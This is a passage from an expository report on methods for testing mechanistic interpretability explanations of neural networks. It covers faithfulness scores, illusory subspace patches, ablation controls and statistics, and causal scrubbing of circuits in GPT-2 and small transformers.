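| Input | Network | Circuit | Circuit minus network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 0 |

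The circuit's average logit difference is 3, the same as the network's, so its faithfulness score is 3 / 3 = 100%. But the circuit does not match the network's logit difference on any of the four inputs. On the fourth, it makes the wrong answer about 2.7 times as likely as the right one, while the network makes the right answer about 20 times as likely as the wrong one. Scoring each input separately and then averaging also gives 100%, because the network's logit difference is 3 on every input. The separate scores are 200%, 167%, 67% and −33%.

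Two simple measurements show the problem. The first is the average absolute error, (3 + 2 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5, which is nearly as large as the logit difference the circuit is meant to reproduce. The second is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network prefer the same answer, which is 75%. It is best to report both, because the average error does not show whether any answer flipped, and the circuit's 6 and 2 both count as perfect matches for 3 when only the preferred answers are compared.

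For the real IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores on individual prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average. Otherwise, the choice of components may have balanced scores far above 100% on some prompts against scores below 0% on others. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average. Breaking the results down by type of prompt can also show whether the errors are concentrated in one group.

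Averages over inputs can also be misleading for single components. In Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda found heads for which self-repair appeared moderate on average. On individual tokens, the repair ranged from almost none to far more than the head's original contribution. A statement such as "later components restore 70% of this head's effect" may therefore not be true of any particular input.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference, because it combines two logits into one number, can improve even when a patch hasn't restored the mechanism. If the network strongly favours the wrong name on the corrupted input, any patch that damages the network indiscriminately will tend to even out the probabilities, which moves the logit difference in the right direction. Looking at each name's logit separately guards against this.

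### Dormant pathways: the right effect by an unused route

The remaining problem concerns a finer kind of intervention. Instead of replacing a component's whole activation, an experimenter can replace only the part that lies along one direction, v. If h is the activation on the current input and h′ is the activation on a second input, the patched activation is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

where v has length 1. Researchers do this because a quantity such as "which name came first" may occupy a single direction in a large activation. They often find v by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction until patching it changes the output as their explanation predicts. It is tempting to conclude that the network stores the quantity along v.

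Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this conclusion can be false. Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

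Now take the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), and patch along it from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). The patch adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. This is the output for an input of 5, even though the third unit still holds its old value of 1. The difference in the first unit determined how far the patch moved the activations along v, and that movement activated the second unit. Patching either unit alone would have left the output at 1.

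Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They chose a block of neurons located after the heads that signal which name to avoid and before the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this block. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream only 768 numbers wide, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation cannot affect anything later. The researchers used DAS to train two directions to carry the order of the two names, one in the neurons' activations and the other in the residual stream at about the same depth. The table shows how much each patch reduced the network's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means that the average preference disappeared.

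| Patch | Neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the neurons' output or, in the residual stream, the part that the name movers do not read. In the residual stream, patching works with the learned direction, with that direction minus its disconnected part, and with the whole activation. Among the neurons, patching the learned direction has a large effect, but the effect mostly vanishes when the researchers remove the disconnected part, which should have been irrelevant. Patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers could even find a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the success of a learned direction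 is little evidence of what training put there.

They report the same pattern for facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in the space of a layer's neurons could change the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but patching all of the layer's neurons had a negligible effect.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the inventors of DAS and their colleagues, disputes how much of this is an illusion. It first applies the test to the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine mechanism seems to fail the test.

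This objection depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' test patches the whole line through the vector, which in effect restores its length to 1, and the output then reaches 5. But the output also reaches 5 when the direction they built to be illusory gets the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The example is too small for the test to distinguish the real route from the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues say in a footnote that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the three hidden units would swap the roles.

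Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. In the IOI experiment, patching the learned direction among the neurons made the network give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They would treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage reduction in the right answer's lead can mean little. If its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure in the original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that removes nearly half of the preference is important, and three like it would change the answer.

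The defence based on success rate does not work for the factual experiment, where the patches did change the answers. Wu and colleagues object that each direction in that experiment was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. A direction found this way may only insert the second fact's answer. This criticism is fair, and testing on new facts would address it. It does not apply to the IOI result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

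More generally, Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". Real activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, and they see no reason for a good description of a representation to exclude those directions. In their view, Makelov and colleagues discovered facts about the network's geometry. The two groups disagree less about this block of neurons, since Wu and colleagues also conclude that it carries hardly any information about name order. They differ on whether the DAS result was misleading or just weak.

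Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to check such cases without settling that argument. Their reference is the effect of patching the whole activation, which involves no training. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part separately add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the IOI experiment, this means the rest of the neurons' activation moved the output in the opposite direction by about 55 percentage points (46.7 plus 8). Even for the direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues present as a success, the effect of patching exceeds the reference by 17 points.

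Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this kind of excess to how researchers train the directions. The usual training objectives keep rewarding larger effects, so training selects directions that overshoot. In fourteen models, they patched the last state before the output and changed only the objective, training the directions to match the effect of patching the whole state. This removed most of the excess. Inside the networks, the usual objective also produced effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Their explanation is compatible with Makelov and colleagues' account, since the objective explains why training picks a particular direction and a dormant pathway explains how that direction can have an effect.

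The check is the same on either account. Anyone who finds a direction with a strong effect should also patch the whole component and, where possible, patch the direction with its disconnected part removed. If the effect depends on leaving the rest of the component unpatched, the experiment has not shown that the network normally uses that direction.

### Lesions in a chip that engineers understand

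Nobody knows the correct explanation of a neural network, so the result of an ablation can't be checked against it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the same kind of experiment on a system that people had designed, the MOS 6502 processor from the 1970s. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and their connections to run three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might damage a small area of a brain, and checked whether each game still started.

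Disabling a transistor had no effect in a little under half of the cases and stopped all three games in about as many. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for one game but not for the other two. By the usual logic of lesion studies, one might call them *Donkey Kong* transistors or *Space Invaders* transistors.

The chip has no transistors dedicated to a single game. Its transistors form small circuits for simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. A transistor looks specific to *Donkey Kong* if that game needs a certain operation while starting and the other two games do not. The lesion results correctly identified which transistors each game depended on, but were wrong as descriptions of what those transistors do.

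Testing more games would have exposed the false labels, since any other program that needs the same operation would also fail. Finding a part's true function takes a different experiment. A circuit that adds three binary digits has only eight possible inputs, so one can apply all eight and check whether the outputs are the correct sums. An ablation can show that a part matters for a behaviour, but not what the part computes. For example, a fault in an adder and a fault in the circuitry that fetches instructions can stop a game in the same way.

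## When is ablation enough?

Ablation is enough when a claim is about the effect of removing part of a network. This covers claims that a behaviour depends on a component, that a circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network is replaced in a stated way, and that a part left out of an explanation makes no difference. An ablation can also refute a claim about which algorithm a network runs, if that algorithm implies an effect that the experiment doesn't find, but it can't establish the algorithm by itself. Even for the claims it tests directly, an ablation needs several safeguards before its result is good evidence.

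### Does the behaviour depend on this component?

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested these safeguards on a small version of the induction task. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, and GPT-2 Small had to predict the fourth. Huang zero-ablated each of the 144 heads in turn and ranked them by how much this lowered the log-probability of the correct word.

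Huang first found that the existing code being audited did not ablate heads. Each head in a layer produces a short vector. The layer joins these vectors end to end, and a matrix called the output projection turns the result into the layer's contribution to the residual stream. The code zeroed a head-sized block of numbers after the projection, when each number can already contain contributions from all twelve heads. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each, u and v, and the projection outputs u + v and u − v. Ablating the first head means setting u to 0, which changes the outputs to v and −v. Setting the first output to 0 instead leaves the second as u − v, which still depends on both heads.

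The effects Huang measured in these two ways had a correlation of only 0.057 across the 144 heads, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The faulty ranking would not have looked wrong by itself. Huang therefore runs automatic checks before each experiment to confirm that the intervention zeroes exactly the requested head's numbers and that the original output returns when the intervention is switched off.

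Huang also found that accuracy was a poor measure of ablation's effects on these tasks. GPT-2 Small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, but 0.0% of the simple sums used as a comparison task. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, so it couldn't show whether an ablation harmed the sums. Near 100%, accuracy can miss large changes. If the right word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same, but the log-probability falls by 0.41 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Huang used log-probability throughout because it could still change on both tasks.

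The third finding came from matched controls. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts, then measured their effects again on another 100, because a head can rank highly partly by luck. On the new prompts, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average effect was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 nats for another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five. Matching the layers is important because four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where any damage can spread through the rest of the network. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads, which gives p = 0.001 for each comparison.

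These results support the claim that copying depends on the five heads, but they don't show that the heads specialise in copying. Ablating them also affected the sums, and the effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger. About 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the outcome, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and about 27% of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, ablating the chosen heads did affect copying much more than sums (a difference of 0.492 nats, p = 0.001). Sums that a model never gets right are a questionable comparison, and a second task it can do would give a clearer answer. Huang also used only zero ablation and a single split of the prompts.

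The 95% confidence interval for the average effect on copying was 0.353 to 0.474 nats. This interval shows how precisely the experiment measured the average, but readers can easily mistake it for the spread of effects across prompts. With 100 prompts, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 nats, so the ablations probably had little effect on some prompts and a much larger effect on others. A report should give both the confidence interval and the standard deviation.

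Li and Subramani found a similar lack of specificity in their circuits for six tasks. They had extracted each circuit from 1,000 examples, and they zero-ablated it on 200 new ones. Their controls were random sets with the same numbers of heads and neuron blocks. On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit did clearly more damage than removing the control. They then calculated

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated) − (average accuracy lost on that task when another task's circuit is ablated)

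The average gap was 0.7 percentage points for one extraction method and 5.4 for the other, so a task often depended on another task's circuit nearly as much as on its own. Circuits made of single neurons had much larger gaps, 29.4 and 26.8 points, but these circuits varied from example to example. In the median case, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. Random controls can show that a component matters more than most, but the experimenter has to measure other behaviours to show that it matters specifically for one.

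Another possibility is that any disturbance of the same size at the same place would have done the same damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested this in image-recognition networks. Mean-ablating a block adds x̄ − x to the residual stream, where x is the block's output and x̄ is its average. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order, which preserves the disturbance's size and location but removes its relation to what the block computed.

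In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines attention with Mamba layers, the shuffled disturbances did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablations. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled ones. Part of this contrast arises because removing a single block lowered MambaVision's accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, compared with 2.1 in DeiT-Small, so there was less damage to explain. The shuffled control can also be too damaging. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control on MambaVision, which flips the signs of random entries without changing their sizes, and it gave nearly the same result as shuffling.

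### Is the circuit sufficient?

A sufficiency claim is complete only if it specifies what replaces the ablated components, as in "these heads perform the task when every other head is set to its average activation". Researchers use such tests to validate circuits, for example in weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights at zero. But a faithfulness score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what a random circuit would score.

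Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made such comparisons in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, where they tested six circuits. Two belong to transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuit is known. The other four come from trained transformers: the induction circuit, the IOI circuit, a circuit that completes phrases like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and one that predicts variable names in Python documentation strings. Each test rejects its null hypothesis if the data would be very unlikely were that hypothesis true.

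Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the full network on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The test counts how often it does.
- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full network's scores. The test measures the association between the two lists of scores, then shuffles one list many times to see how often chance produces an association as strong.
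- **Minimality.** For each connection in the circuit, the null hypothesis is that removing it changes the score more than removing a useless connection would, in over 90% of comparisons. To obtain connections that are presumably useless, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new connections. A circuit fails if the test rejects the null hypothesis for any connection, after a correction for the number of connections tested.

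The equivalence test compares a circuit with the network that contains it, and considers only which of them scores higher. An equivalence test in this report's sense instead compares the network with a separate program. In the earlier four-input example, the circuit had a higher logit difference than the network on two inputs and a lower one on the other two. This 50% share is exactly what the null hypothesis allows, even though the circuit did not match the network on any input.

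| Circuit | Share of inputs on which it beats the network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Scores identical | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Documentation strings | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the documentation-string circuit is listed as minimal in the paper's main results, but an appendix reports that it failed the minimality test and that fewer than half of its connections had a significant effect.

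A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data do not reject the null hypothesis. This can happen because the null hypothesis is true or because there are too few data to reject it. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference, so the failures are more informative than the induction circuit's pass on independence.

Two more flexible tests compare each circuit with 100 random ones, and a circuit needs positive evidence to pass. In the sufficiency test, the circuit's scores must be closer to the full network's than those of at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and later-year circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the network's connections, and the other two passed against random circuits with 30%. All four are much better than chance, though none passed the equivalence test.

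The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the documentation-string circuit failed when they could include its own connections. For the IOI and later-year tasks, Shi and colleagues also found that replacing only the circuit's activations with those from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing the entire network's. This did not happen under zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. They could also delete about half of the later-year circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

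### Is the part really irrelevant?

Any explanation that names a few components implies that the rest can be ignored, and ablating the rest is the direct way to check. Researchers often do this badly: they ablate a part, find no statistically significant effect and conclude that there is none. A small or noisy experiment will usually show no significant effect even if the part matters.

It is better to decide in advance how large an effect would be negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. To compare real and shuffled ablations, Kousar and Zia set a margin of ±0.10 percentage points before their main runs. The 90% interval for the average difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016, so they could conclude that the difference was negligible. An interval from −0.5 to +0.5 would also have included zero, but it would not have ruled out differences larger than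 the margin.

Components that seem unimportant when ablated one at a time may still matter together, for example when they can stand in for one another, as in self-repair. In the smallest MambaVision network, ablating one of the six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 0.49 points on average, or about 3 points summed over all six. Ablating all six at once lowered it by 20.6 points. Shuffled disturbances of the same sizes lowered it by 7.8 points, so most of the loss came from removing what the blocks had computed. Across three network sizes and both types of block, ablating the whole group lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate effects. Showing that twenty components are unimportant therefore requires ablating all twenty together.

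### Repeated checks and long searches

The usual error rates assume that the researcher planned one test and ran it once. In practice, researchers watch results come in, stop when the answer looks clear, and try one component after another. A 95% confidence interval computed once has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value, but a researcher who recomputes it after every prompt has many more chances to be misled. Testing 144 attention heads at the 5% level will flag about seven even if none has any effect.

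Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to keep the error rates valid. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score. If δ is the acceptable chance of error and the number of trials n is fixed in advance, the interval extends

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

on either side of the observed average. To allow a check after every trial, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) replaces δ at the nth check with a smaller allowance:

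δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Over all possible n, these allowances add up to δ, so the chance that the interval ever misses the true average is at most δ, no matter when the researcher stops. This requires a wider interval. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 trials, it extends 0.070 on either side instead of 0.030.

A second version of CIF gives narrower intervals by testing each possible average m with a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and after each trial multiplies it by 1 + λ(Y − m), where Y is the new score and λ is a stake chosen from earlier results. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, so the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. CIF rules out every m for which the money reaches 20 units. It rules out wrong values quickly when scores vary little, and on the IOI task the interval after 2,000 trials extended only about 0.005 on either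 side.

To test many components, a researcher can divide the error allowance among them. For 144 heads, each test gets 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false result to at most 5%. The researcher has to count every component tested, including any left out of the paper. CIF also lets researchers focus on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. It reweights those results so that the average still applies to the interventions named in the original claim.

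Asiaee applied the method to IOI circuits by running GPT-2 Small on a corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's activations from a clean one. With 13 heads restored, 102 trials were enough to certify that they recovered at least 90% of the logit difference on average, while the simpler intervals needed 1,875. But the three name movers alone met the same standard after 110 trials, probably because restoration tends to overstate the importance of late components. A circuit with a trustworthy, certified score can therefore still be wrong, and Asiaee says explicitly that CIF does not address whether an explanation captures the causal structure.

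The certificate also applies only to the stated interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a small digit-recognition network with a compressed version of it while swapping in hidden values from other images. The two agreed in 98.4% of trials when each hidden value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

Dividing the error allowance is impractical when an algorithm searches for the best set of heads, because there are too many possible sets. Pythia-410M's 384 heads can form more than 10²² sets of twelve. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) instead use a selection-matched null, rerunning the whole search on data with the effect removed.

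Their prompts contain 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They measure how much the model's preference between the two words changes with the number of Bs. Their algorithm ranks all 384 heads, tests the top 192 individually, keeps 48, and builds a set of up to twelve. It searches for heads where ablation removes the change in preference and patching reproduces it.

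The null uses matched pairs of prompts, one with many Bs and one with few. For each pair, a simulated coin toss decides whether to swap the labels "high" and "low". This removes any consistent difference between high and low, but the algorithm can still pick heads that happen to fit the random labels. Li and colleagues repeated the search 99 times with new coin tosses. The original search scored 2.69, more than any of the repeats, which gives p = 1/100, the lowest value possible with 99 repeats. They could run the test only when the Bs and Cs were in random order, because their three other arrangements allow only one sequence for each count, which leaves just one distinct pair to relabel.

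This rules out noise as the source of the search's result. It is a fairly weak test, though, because the score can't exceed the total change in preference. Random relabelling of 96 pairs would typically shrink a change of about 3 to about 0.3, so even a mediocre set of heads could score above the null if the model responds strongly to the counts. Matched controls give better evidence that the particular heads matter. In a separate run with randomly ordered symbols, ablating the selected heads removed 87% of the change, compared with 7% for random heads from the same layers.

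Li and colleagues also tested the heads they selected on a different kind of data. They chose eight heads using only symbol prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers, then ablated them while the model read 16 short written reports and judged which of two states more of the reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points from 77%. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

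### Can an ablation refute an algorithm?

A proposed algorithm often implies what an ablation should do, so an ablation can test it. If the induction circuit works as described, cutting the connection between its two heads should lower the logit of "Potter" at the second "Harry". If the logit stays the same, and researchers find no backup among the other heads, the explanation is wrong. The test is most convincing if they write down beforehand which inputs should be affected and by roughly how much.

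A successful prediction is weaker evidence, because a different algorithm may predict the same effect. For example, one version of find-and-repeat copies from the most recent occurrence and another copies from the first. Both need the two heads, so ablating either head would stop both versions from producing "Potter". Random controls or a larger sample would not show which version a network follows. To tell them apart, a researcher needs inputs for which the two versions give different outputs, or an intervention that changes the information passed between the heads instead of erasing it.

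The role of the eight heads that Li and colleagues found is similarly unclear. They may weigh the evidence in the reports, or they may only help the model write "yes" or "no" after other components have weighed it. Ablating them could lower accuracy in either case.

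## What is gained by swapping activations that the explanation calls equivalent?

Ablating a component erases its information, so an explanation usually predicts only that the network will do worse. Experimenters can test the explanation more strictly by replacing that information with other, known information. The explanation must then predict a particular new output, or no change if it treats the old and new information as equivalent. As in an equivalence test, researchers must first write down the steps of the claimed algorithm, but they check those steps by intervening on the network.

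### One swap in a network that adds

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers and has three hidden units, L1, L2 and L3. Suppose a researcher thinks that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers, that L1 holds the third, and that the output unit adds the two.

On the input [1, 3, 5], L3 should hold 4, and the network outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6], L3 should hold 9, and the network outputs 15. The researcher runs the network on [1, 3, 5] again, but gives L3 the activation it had on [4, 5, 6]. If the explanation is right, the output will be 9 + 5 = 14. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

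Other accounts of L3 predict other outputs:

| What L3 holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

Ablating L3 would make the answer wrong in each of the first three cases, so the result would not distinguish them. A single swap can also be ambiguous. If L3 held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, the same as if it held the sum of the last two. Taking L3's activation from [4, 5, 9] instead would distinguish these two possibilities, because the output would be 12 if L3 held the first number and 15 if it held the sum.

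Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of swaps after which the network gives the output that the explanation predicts. If N is the network, H is the claimed algorithm and S is the variable that L3 is supposed to hold, then

IIA = Pr[N(x; L3 = L3(x′)) = H(x; S = S(x′))]

for randomly chosen inputs x and x′. A network can get every ordinary sum right and still have a low IIA, because it may reach the right answers by other steps.

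If the algorithm and the network match under every allowed intervention, and in the intermediate variables as well as the output, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition using two maps. One, τ, translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. In simplified notation, the condition is

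τ(state of N after i) = state of H after ω(i)

So intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm.

The main example from Geiger and colleagues is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network in which two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The neurons have equal values only when x₁ = x₂, so τ maps equal values to "same" and unequal values to "different".

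The correct answer is no for an input whose first pair match and whose second pair do not. If an experimenter gives the two neurons the values they have when the first pair differ, the algorithm treats both pairs as different and predicts yes. The network should then also output yes, even though the first pair in the input still match.

### How causal scrubbing chooses the swaps

An experimenter who picks swaps by hand may miss the ones that would reveal a mistake in the explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, derives the swaps from the explanation itself. If an explanation treats two inputs as equivalent for some component, swapping the component's activations between them should not hurt the network's performance. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows simultaneously and measures how well the network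 still performs.

The researcher has to state a hypothesis in three parts:

- a graph of the network's computation, which shows its components and which of them feed into which
- a graph of the interpretation, which shows the steps of the claimed algorithm
- a correspondence that assigns each step of the algorithm to a component

The researcher may redraw the network's graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as its output stays the same on every input. Under the hypothesis, any component or connection without a counterpart in the interpretation is unimportant.

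Redwood Research's example is a network that takes three numbers and decides whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D answers yes if either check succeeds. The third number and another component, C, do not matter. With numbers chosen for illustration, one round of scrubbing might go like this:

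1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes.
2. Any other input with the answer yes should be equally good for D. Draw one at random, say (2, 9, 1).
3. On (2, 9, 1), A's check should fail and B's should succeed. For A, draw an input whose first number is also at most 3, say (1, 7, 8). For B, draw one whose second number is also greater than 3, say (0, 4, 4).
4. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 1 and take A's other two numbers from another random input. Do the same for B, keeping the second number, 4.
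5. C should not matter, so run it on a random input, as in resample ablation.
6. Compute D from these activations of A, B and C, and compare the network's output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

None of the original three numbers remains. A's check would have succeeded on the reference input and now fails, but that should be harmless because B's check still succeeds. The procedure works recursively from the output back towards the inputs, identifying at each component which other inputs would have done equally well. It repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answers a high probability.

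The usual score places this average between two reference points:

score = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss) × 100%

The researchers compute the shuffled loss by pairing the network's outputs with the right answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the average loss unchanged. An appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* cautions that the score can be negative or exceed 100%, and that it means little as a fraction.

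The shuffled loss is also a very weak baseline, because matching confident answers to the wrong questions gives a higher loss than assigning every answer equal probability. Suppose two answers are equally common and a network gives the right one a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. Shuffling makes about half of its answers wrong and raises the loss to 2.31. If scrubbing destroyed all the useful information and left the network giving each answer a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69 and the score would still be 70%.

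### Parentheses and induction heads

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The sequence "(()" fails because it has more opening than closing parentheses. The sequence "())(" has two of each, but it also fails because its second closing parenthesis has nothing to close.

The researchers made three claims. The first was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, while the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The second claim was that an earlier head computes the proportion of opening parentheses, and that the first two heads read this and the identity of the first parenthesis from the first position. The third claim described how the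 remaining head tracks the depth of nesting at each position.

| Claims tested | Score |
|---|---|
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

The score fell as the claims became more specific, because specific claims allow more replacements. With all three claims, a single run could combine activations from up to 51 inputs. A lower score for a detailed hypothesis can therefore be more impressive than a higher score for a vague one. The hypothesis that every part of the network and every detail of the input matters would allow no replacements, so it would score 100%.

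Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong, either because it left out some pathways or because it misidentified what some components compute. The explanation looks worse when judged by the loss itself, which was originally only 0.0003. If balanced and unbalanced sequences were equally common, the shuffled loss would be at least 0.69, so at a score of 72% the scrubbed loss would be at least 0.19, more than 600 times the original.

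The second application was to induction heads, the later heads in the circuit that completes "Harry" with "Potter". An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to, and it attends most where the two match. It then copies information, called the value, from that position. On the simple account, the query comes only from the current token, "Harry". The key at "Potter" comes only from the output of the early head, which records that the preceding token was "Harry". The value comes only from the token "Potter".

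*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests of this account in a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no neurons. The researchers used ordinary web text, cut off after tokens for which repeating what followed the same token earlier is often a good guess. They kept the passages where repetition would be wrong, because they also wanted to explain what determines when the network repeats.

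The scores for the induction heads use a different zero point from those for the parenthesis checker, so the two sets are not comparable. Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the score is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers. The first three columns of scores come from scrubbing one of the heads' inputs at a time.

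| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also allows the average effects of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

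Allowing three tokens helped because the heads seem to match more than one token. In a passage about the Dursleys, whose name is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", an earlier "D" followed by "urs" predicts the next token better than "urs" alone. Leaving four heads intact gave the highest score but exempted them from most of the test. The researchers preferred the last version, in which three of these heads act as if they always attended to the current token. This assumption is nearly right because the heads mostly attend to copies of that token, which carry the same information.

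The simple account recovered only 35% of the gap, which shows that on ordinary text the same heads rely on much more information than the account mentions. The account could still be correct about how the network continues a repeated random sequence. When the researchers described the experiment to some of the people who had written an earlier paper on induction heads, those people guessed the result roughly correctly. The 86% also deserves some caution because the researchers used the score to guide their revisions. The final hypothesis should also be tested on text that played no part in choosing it.

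### What a score can hide

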